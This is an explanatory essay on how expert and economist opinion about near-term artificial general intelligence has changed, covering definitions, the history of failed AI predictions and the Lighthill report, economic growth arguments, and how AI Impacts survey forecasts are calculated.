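# Changing expert opinion on near-term AGI, and when skepticism about it is reasoned

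## What is claimed when people say AGI is near

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as a skilled person. In this debate, "near" usually means within about ten years, so by the mid-2030s. The AI company Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027.

People who argue about whether AGI is near often talk past each other, because the claim combines a definition, a date, a probability and, usually, an unstated prediction about the economy. Two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about any one of these.

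### What a system must do to count

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which criticizes the concept of AGI, objects that "cognitive" seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues.

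Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the family based purely on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that AI had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, from 2024 and 2025 sources, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. A small poll is consistent with this. Of 103 AI researchers who answered the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează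 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported.

The largest surveys of AI researchers don't use the term AGI. AI Impacts, the research group that has run them since 2016, asks instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact wording, and both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Both milestones could therefore be reached while people still did most jobs.

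Superintelligence goes a step further than AGI and means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked about machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", and the median respondent gave it only a 10% chance of arriving within two years after HLMI.

Suppose an AI could draft contracts, find precedents and advise clients in writing better than nine lawyers in ten, and could do as well at accounting, programming and every other desk job. Without hands, it still couldn't fix a leaking sink.

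Definitions of AGI differ on whether physical skills count. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, counts only non-physical work. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The forecasting website Metaculus includes robotic skills among its four conditions. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the robotics condition makes the Metaculus definition too strict, but that the definition is also too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

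| Definition | Does the desk system qualify? |
|---|---|
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute wording | Yes, if customers can buy it and it runs cheaply enough |
| AGI, Metaculus wording | No, because it has no robotic skills |
| High-level machine intelligence | No, because fixing a sink is a task |
| Full automation of labor | No, because plumbing is an occupation |
| Superintelligence | Unclear: beating nine lawyers in ten is a long way from leaving the best one far behind |

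HLMI and full automation of labor are defined almost identically, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, but researchers gave very different dates for them. In answers from December 2024, the date for a 50% chance was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for automating all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in every earlier round and do not know what causes it. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instruction rules out. "The year experts expect AGI" in these surveys therefore depends on which of the two questions a writer uses.

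### Ability, diffusion and growth

Even with the definition fixed, "AGI is near" tends to carry three claims at once.

The ability claim is that some AI system will soon be able to do nearly all cognitive work. The diffusion claim is that firms and households will then adopt it over a few years instead of a few decades. (Diffusion is economists' word for the spread of a technology after its invention.) The growth claim is that the economy will change on an unprecedented scale as a result.

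Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. They observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be right.

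Someone can accept the ability claim but reject the diffusion claim. Even if an AI company has the desk system running in 2030, courts may still require a licensed human to sign the filings, law firms may need years to reorganise around the system, and some clients will want a person in the room.

If every law firm did adopt it, a contract that used to cost thousands of dollars would cost almost nothing. People would be better off, but much of the gain would never appear in national income because nobody would pay for it. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) takes this possibility seriously and does not much dispute the ability claim, but still expects only a modest improvement in the median American's income through 2035. It cites a 2001 prediction by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was early to predict AI-driven abundance, that improving technology should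 soon push US growth above 3.5% a year. From 2002 to 2024, growth beat that figure only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, even though computers improved enormously and spread everywhere. The argument is weakest when it extends this history to AGI, because none of those computers could do a lawyer's job.

Anthropic's own economists also treat AI's abilities, adoption by businesses and productivity gains as separate assumptions in the scenarios described in the Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but companies do not use it everywhere they could, and the US economy ends up 8.3% larger than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI automates nearly all knowledge work, businesses adopt it very quickly, and the economy ends up 32.4% larger.

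Someone might give the ability claim a probability of 60%, fast diffusion a 50% chance if the ability arrives, and unprecedented growth a 30% chance if both happen. The chance of all three is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%. This person can consistently believe that AGI is probably near and that an economic explosion is unlikely. Even a strong argument against the growth claim therefore does little to weaken the ability claim. The ability can also matter even if diffusion is slow, because a system with dangerous skills in hacking or biology could have serious effects long before most firms have bought it.

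The most far-reaching position in the debate is what Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the "superintelligence perspective". People who hold it expect AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years (recursive self-improvement), superintelligence to follow quickly, and radical transformation shortly after that. Williams, a sympathetic skeptic, points out that each prediction includes a direction, a speed and a scale, and that the best counterarguments challenge only the speed and scale. Someone can doubt that superintelligence is a few years away and still think AGI by 2035 is quite likely.

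The claim in dispute varies with who is disagreeing. In August 2026 Morning Consult polled 10,980 US adults and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Yet in *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong in each. That suggests the two groups disagree largely about what AI will be able to do. Engineers and economists more often disagree about how AI will spread and affect economic growth.

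### Credence, and the difference between plausible and probable

A credence is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a person gives to a claim. Most disputes about AGI are over credences, though the people in them often talk as if the only choices were yes and no.

A claim is probable if it is more likely than not, and plausible if its probability is too high to ignore. How high that is depends on the stakes. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an airplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. On those numbers an explosion is improbable, but it is plausible enough that a sensible passenger would not board.

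Consider three people who are asked for the probability of AGI by 2035.

Ana's estimate of 0.1% is a very strong opinion, though it sounds like ordinary caution. Suppose she allows even a 2% chance that the optimists understand the matter better, and they put the probability at 60%. Her own figure must then be at least 1.2%, twelve times what she said. To stay at 0.1%, she has to put the chance that they are right at no more than 1 in 600, which requires an almost conclusive argument that she hardly doubts.

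Ben puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10%, so he thinks it improbable and would bet against it at even odds. His estimate also commits him to thinking it plausible, so he cannot call it science fiction, and he should want governments and employers to give it some thought. If AGI has not arrived by 2035, he will not have been wrong.

Chloe thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2035. She should plan for it, while keeping plans for the 40% chance that it doesn't arrive by then. She can hold this view without taking a position on economic growth or superintelligence.

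Ben's forecast is closer to Chloe's than to Ana's in terms of evidence, even though he and Ana are both doubters. Expressed as odds, moving from Ana's 0.1% to Ben's 10% takes evidence that favors AGI by a factor of 111, while moving from Ben's 10% to Chloe's 60% takes a factor of 13.5. If AGI arrived by 2035, Ben would have given that outcome 100 times the probability Ana did. If it did not, Ana would have given that outcome only about 1.1 times the probability Ben did.

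Real forecasters' estimates span much of this range. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that, if they do, it will be by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039, which puts the typical expert closer to Ben than to either of the others. Those answers date from April and May 2026, months before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. At the other end, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This matches Chloe's credence, but with a far earlier deadline.

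### Whose opinion counts

AI researchers know the technology and its history, but as Grace and colleagues note, they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and their answers in 2023 varied with how the question was asked. Researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by given years put the 50% point 34 years away.

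Staff at the leading AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else. They also tend to have joined because they believed in the project, and their employers profit when others believe in it. The academic surveys probably undercount these staff, since the companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

Economists study how technologies spread and affect output and wages, so their expertise is relevant to the claims about diffusion and growth. It gives them no special insight into whether a machine will be able to do a lawyer's work in 2032.

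Superforecasters, who predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, have given reliable probabilities for elections, wars and other events a year or so out. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to a slow and unprecedented change in technology, and many of them know little about AI. Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters and specialists in one tournament still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of debate.

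Nobody in any of these groups has a track record on AGI itself, but we can trace how their opinions have changed, how far, and in response to what. It is harder to judge whether someone in Ana's position, who still thinks AGI by 2035 is not worth discussing, has an argument strong enough to support such a low probability.

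## Why near-term AGI was long treated as absurd

From the mid-1970s until well into the 2010s, Ana's 0.1% was close to the respectable opinion, at least in public. Researchers who expected human-level machines within a working lifetime risked looking like cranks, and economists who expected machines to replace workers in general risked seeming ignorant of basic economics. Both professions had reasons for their skepticism, some of them good, but the good ones mostly supported a weaker conclusion than the one people drew.

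### The predictions that failed

The founders of AI made confident predictions with deadlines. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would become world chess champion, "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had read the text to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell already had a program that found proofs of theorems, and other groups had machines that played checkers fairly well and designed small electric motors.

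Simon went further in 1960. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, quotes him expecting that in "much less than 25 years" it would be possible to substitute machines "for any and all human functions in organizations". Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, also found that the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine as clever as Newton would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 Good was making a similar prediction for about 1994.

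The most famous prediction is also the least reliably reported. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong and wrote that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could travel about the moon for months. If his account of other researchers' reactions is accurate, though, they weren't much more cautious, and a common remark was "give us 15 years".

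| Year | Who | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can take over every human function in organizations | 1985 | Missed |
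| 1962 | Good | Explosion in science led by machines | 1978 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | AI "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Missed |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to Life | Machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, and he denied predicting it |

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how wild some early AI forecasts were. In 1960, Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. As a defense of Simon, this seems too generous. Comparative advantage concerns what each party is relatively better at, so people can have one even where machines beat them at everything. Simon's prediction about how people and machines would divide the work was separate from his prediction about what machines could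 do.

The misses were good evidence that AI researchers set dates too early. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives a rough estimate of how far the misses should lower anyone's confidence in the next prediction. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success next time is 1 in n + 2. Six failures give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Reaching Ana's 0.1% would take 998 failures.

The rule is crude because it treats quite different predictions as repeats of one trial and starts from even odds, which is far too high for the predictions of AI's founders. A more conservative version counts years instead, giving AI research a 1-in-300 chance of reaching AGI in its first year, 1956, and lowering that chance after each of the 54 failed years through 2009. The chance for the following decade is then about 3%, still more than 25 times Ana's figure.

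Much of the failure also came from early forecasters badly underestimating how much computing they needed. In 1961 Minsky doubted, but thought it possible, that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704. Anyone looking back from 2010 could see this mistake, and could see that computing power was becoming less of an obstacle every year.

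### The Lighthill report and the money

In 1971 the British research council that funded AI wanted an outsider's view of the field, so its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill spent two months on the review. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but condemned the work in between, which aimed at general intelligence.

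Lighthill's main argument was about the "combinatorial explosion". When a program solves problems by searching through possibilities, the number of possibilities grows far faster than the size of its world. Ten blocks can stand in a row in 3.6 million orders, and twenty blocks in about 2.4 billion billion. Programs could handle toy worlds such as a table of colored blocks, but elsewhere they worked only when people had written in a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. Chess programs had reached the level of a county club player. Machine translation had cost enormous sums and produced almost nothing. Meanwhile, respected scientists were writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

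He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever" and reported a consensus that it was unrealistic to expect one in the twentieth century. That forecast was right, though he was wrong about some details. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, but by 1998 banks were using a neural network to read several million checks a day. He also refused to make predictions beyond 2000, because he considered speculation that far ahead too uncertain to base decisions on. People who cited him in 2010 as proof that AGI was a fantasy were applying his conclusion to a period he had deliberately excluded.

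The report's independence is doubtful. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows from the archives that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls "quite a strong steer". Haigh writes that the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. This affects how far to trust Lighthill's selection of evidence, but his argument about search can be judged separately.

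John McCarthy, who had coined the name "artificial intelligence", attacked that argument in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and that much of their work was finding ways round it. "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed", he wrote. But he conceded that the field had been "only moderately successful" and wished that inventors of general theories of intelligence would "express their hopes in a more guarded form". He also mentioned a £250 bet, which he went on to lose, that chess programs would get past amateur level by 1978.

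British support for AI stayed weak for almost a decade after the report, but there is less evidence of a wider "AI winter" in the 1970s. Membership of the main American interest group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. As Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM, such growth would be unusual during a winter.

The AI industry went bust in the late 1980s. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with human specialists, and then found they had to hire new specialists to maintain the rules. The computer maker DEC, whose system for checking orders was the industry's showpiece, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the two-decade slump that followed.

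The collapse is weak evidence about AGI, though. Muehlhauser found that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products, and senior researchers were warning against it. Sponsors also cut funding because failed predictions had disappointed them, so anyone who has already counted those predictions shouldn't count the cuts as a separate reason for doubt.

### Nobody knew how to do it

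The best reason for doubt was that no known method plausibly led to human-level AI. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers were poor at pattern recognition, judgment and insight, and that really different machines might be necessary. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a longer case in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser read it expecting little and came away thinking that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely responded to Dreyfus, and often misdescribed his argument when they did.

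McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take five to 500 years. A range that wide makes sense when nobody knows how to do something. Success in the next few years is unlikely, but success in thirty years can't be ruled out, because nobody can say how far away the missing idea is.

In AI, researchers had also dropped the approach that later worked. Shannon had suggested a computer in which the work is spread over many components and no single one has a simple function, much like a neural network. By 1983, one of the leading AI textbooks had only two sentences on neural networks, explaining why they were left out. Those who kept working on them often avoided the label "AI" and called the work machine learning or pattern recognition.

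### What it cost to bring it up

The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". After the 1980s, AI researchers had even more reason to avoid looking like crackpots. No AI researcher won a Turing Award, computing's highest honor, between 1995 and 2010.

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. A small group around Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg took it up in the early 2000s because "AI" had come to mean narrow tools, and held their first conference in 2008. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that people who talked about AGI in the early 2000s were seen as part of the lunatic fringe, and that people at conferences still rolled their eyes when DeepMind started.

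Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known statement of this attitude. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working to stop AI from turning evil to working on overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison a year later, at a conference the day after a Google program won a game of Go against one of the world's best players.

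Overpopulation on Mars is a silly worry because it's centuries away, so Ng's joke assumes that human-level AI is centuries away too, without giving a reason to think so. Ng's guess was hundreds or thousands of years, followed by "I don't know". But in the 2015 interview Ng also gave an argument. English-to-Chinese translation programs had by then processed nearly every parallel text in the two languages, far more than any person could read, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that the brain must learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2015, but it doesn't show that human-level AI was hundreds of years away.

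The most official statement came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts for a report every few years. The first, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* by Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), covered topics such as transport, home robots and healthcare. On the "more fantastic predictions" in the press, the panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel could have been right even if AGI was twenty years away, because a threat can be serious without being imminent and AGI could arrive without threatening humankind. The astronomer Martin Rees observed in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015) that the two camps differed about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel".

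If saying something would damage people's reputations, their silence is poor evidence of what they believe. The few early surveys are more informative because they recorded people's answers to direct questions.

In 1972 Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later (percentages are rounded). So the field was already split a year before the Lighthill report, when the hype was supposedly at its height. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects later surveys. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the median answer was that computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Three years later, 21 people at the AGI-09 conference gave a 10% chance of a machine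 passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

These samples are tiny, the questions differ, and people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to be optimists. But in 2013 researchers at Oxford asked the hundred most-cited people in AI, and the 29 who replied also gave 2040 as the year by which AGI was 50% likely. When AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, the median estimate was 2061. Few of Ng's peers would have put AGI a thousand years away. Researchers were more dismissive in public than in their private estimates, out of habit.

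### What economists relied on

Economists came to a similar attitude for different reasons. Wilkins's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes their old consensus as a belief that AI might upend the job market without destroying it, just as cash machines had not eliminated bank tellers.

This view rested on one of the oldest lessons in economics, that there is no fixed amount of work to go round. Suppose a machine halves the labor needed to make a shirt. Shirts get cheaper, and people buy more of them or spend the savings on other things, which someone has to make. Economists had explained this to a worried public for generations, and they had been right each time.

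The lesson shows that new work will appear, but not that people will do it. If a machine can also do the new work for ten cents an hour, employers have no reason to pay a person much more than that. The economist Wassily Leontief made this point in 1983 using the example of horses. Demand for transport and farm power kept growing in the twentieth century, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

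The bank-teller case has the same limit. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, made it famous in 2015. Cash machines cut the number of tellers a typical city branch needed from about 20 to 13. That made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling the bank's services. This depended on the machine doing only part of the job. Customers later began banking on their phones, banks closed branches, and by the early 2020s the number of American tellers had fallen by more than a third from its peak. The case was a good guide to how cash machines affect employment, but AGI by definition could also do the rest of the teller's desk work.

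Past alarms about automation were a stronger reason for doubt, at least about predicted dates. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that automation would soon break the link between jobs and incomes. Five years later US unemployment was 3.5%. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two, and by 2019 unemployment was below 4% again. Like the predictions of Simon and Minsky, this record is strong evidence against the next alarm about a machine that does some tasks, but weaker evidence against an alarm about one that does them all, because that case is untested.

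Economists' best evidence against the claim that AGI would speed up growth was how steady growth had been. Income per person in the United States had risen by close to 2% a year since about 1870, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers. Anyone who said that AGI would raise the growth rate had to explain why none of those inventions had. But for most of history income per person hardly grew at all, so an economist in 1750 who extended the trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

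### The economists who did the work

William Nordhaus, who won the economics Nobel in 2018, took the idea seriously. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021, tests whether computing could make economic growth keep accelerating. In his model, this depends on how easily firms can replace labor with computers. If replacement is hard, labor stays scarce, takes a growing share of income and holds growth back. If it is easy and computers keep getting cheaper, the share of income going to the owners of capital rises towards 100%. Owners can reinvest output to make more machines but not more workers, so growth speeds up. Growth can also accelerate if consumers shift their spending towards digital goods as these get cheaper.

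An approaching singularity should show up in ordinary economic statistics as faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of computers in that capital. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and productivity growth had slowed. A couple were positive, including the one for capital's share of income, but the trends were so slow that the economy would take something like a century to reach the threshold.

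Skeptics ought to proceed as Nordhaus did, by saying which observations would change the verdict and then checking for them. His tests could show that the economy of 2015 was nowhere near a singularity, but not how close a laboratory was to AGI, because national statistics reflect a technology only after firms have adopted it.

Very few economists modeled full automation before 2022. Robin Hanson did so in a 2001 paper on growth with machine intelligence, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones did so in 2017 in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In the 2017 analysis, growth can stay steady under gradual automation as long as some essential tasks still need people, but this result does not extend to full automation.

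In the simplest model of an economy where machines do everything, output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is how much each unit of it produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at a rate of sA − d. With s at 25%, d at 5% and A at 0.3, that is 2.5% a year. Doubling A raises growth to 10%, and doubling it again raises growth to 25%. Each improvement in technology therefore raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in an ordinary economy it makes people richer but growth returns to its old rate once the improvements stop.

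*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a 2020 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, covers the whole small literature and sorts the models by what they imply for growth and wages. The results range from slightly faster growth to infinite output in finite time, and from soaring to collapsing wages. Most of the models are textbook growth theory with one or two assumptions changed, and any graduate student could have worked through them. Few economists did, which suggests that the profession mostly ignored full automation because it sounded silly, not because anyone had examined the idea and found a mistake.

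## What surveys of AI researchers show

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost the same questions four times since 2016, so its surveys are the best record of how their opinions have changed. In 2016 the researchers' combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. By December 2024 that date was 2042.

| Answers given | Researchers analyzed | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labor |
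|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2022 and 2023 figures from Grace and colleagues, and the December 2024 figures from Portfolio.

For its first two rounds, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues. For the latest round it invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 replies, but it excluded almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 21 months after collecting the answers.

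Portfolio describes the change as a fall in the expected wait from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are time passing, and the other 19 are a change of opinion. Almost all of that change came after 2022. The expected date barely moved in the previous six years, despite GPT-3 and AlphaFold, and then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months.

ChatGPT came out during those 15 months, but AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two venues to six, so part of the shift could come from surveying different people. ChatGPT is still the likelier cause, because the forecast date moved another five years earlier between 2023 and 2024, when the venues stayed the same.

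### Whether the same people changed their minds

Each AI Impacts survey draws a new sample. Most of the researchers who published in 2023 did not publish in 2015, and many of them entered the field after deep learning had started to work. The forecast date could therefore move earlier without anyone changing their mind.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey that was the first to go back to earlier respondents. The team contacted 3,030 researchers, including people who had answered in 2016, and 524 replied. Among those who answered both times, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Yet the 2019 respondents seemed more optimistic than the 2016 ones about narrower milestones, such as a machine that can assemble any LEGO set or compose a Top 40 song.

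Fast progress in deep learning between 2016 and 2019 made researchers more optimistic about particular tasks, but they did not expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) any sooner. This is evidence against the idea that experts move their forecasts earlier whenever AI improves. It is weak evidence of what the same researchers would answer now, because the later survey was done in 2019, before GPT-3.

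### How a date like 2047 comes about

AI Impacts calculates the 50% date from survey answers, which came from 1,714 people in 2023. The date is easily mistaken for the year in which researchers expect HLMI, or the year by which half of them expect it.

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance that HLMI exists to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits each person's three answers with a smooth curve that rises from 0% towards 100% over time. It averages these curves in each year, and the 50% date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

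Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 10%, 30% and 95%. The average is 45% and the median, the middle answer, is 30%. By 2045 their probabilities have risen to 15%, 40% and 98%, so the average is 51% and the 50% date is about 2045. But two of the three think HLMI probably won't exist by then. If AI Impacts used the median instead of the average, the date would be when the middle researcher reached 50%, perhaps 2052.

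Averaging also hides how strongly the doubters doubt. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 0.1% chance by 2035 and Ben gives it 10%. Their average is 5.05%. If Ana had said 1%, ten times as much, the average would have risen only to 5.5%. Averaging the odds geometrically would show the difference more clearly, giving about 1% in the first case and 3.2% in the second. But that method doesn't work on the survey data, because many researchers answer exactly 0% or 100%.

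Averaging the years respondents gave is not sensible. In 2023, the mean answer for when full automation of labor would reach a 50% chance was 784,000 years, because a few people wrote in enormous numbers, while the median was 70 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 calculation with several changes. He used curves that pass exactly through each person's three points. The original curves can miss those points badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The misses mostly cancel out, though, and the overall result hardly changed. He also replaced the average with the median, which changes the 20% and 80% dates considerably but the 50% date very little. He has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement.

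His most useful change was to show how much the researchers disagree. He pooled the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labor, and found that a quarter of researchers gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. A single date doesn't show this disagreement, and neither does AI Impacts' published margin of error, which measures how precisely the survey estimates the average. With thousands of answers, that estimate is very precise.

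The raw answers of people who gave probabilities, before any curve fitting, are easier to interpret.

| Time from October 2023 | HLMI: median answer | HLMI: middle 70% of answers | Full automation of labor: median answer | Full automation of labor: middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% | 2% | 0% to 30% |
| 40 years (50 for full automation) | 50% | 10% to 95% | 10% | 0% to 60% |

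In October 2023, the typical researcher who answered about HLMI within ten years agreed with Ben. People like Ana were also common, as were people nearly as confident as Chloe, who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035. Both camps are large, so the surveys don't support saying that experts think AGI is near or that they think it's far off.

The surveys also show that researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. Researchers asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely said 20, while those asked how likely it was within 20 years said 30%. AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, so the difference comes from the wording. Since such a small change moved the answer by 20 percentage points, many researchers probably don't have a settled forecast and make one up when asked. The trend is more trustworthy than any of the dates, because AI Impacts has used both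 wordings in every round.

### Why full automation of labor comes decades later

The columns for full automation of labor in that table are much harder to reconcile with the others. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, full automation of labor should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Yet the median researcher gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and full automation of labor only a 10% chance within 50 years.

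Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But something about the questions must be producing the gap, and they are known to differ in two ways besides their definitions.

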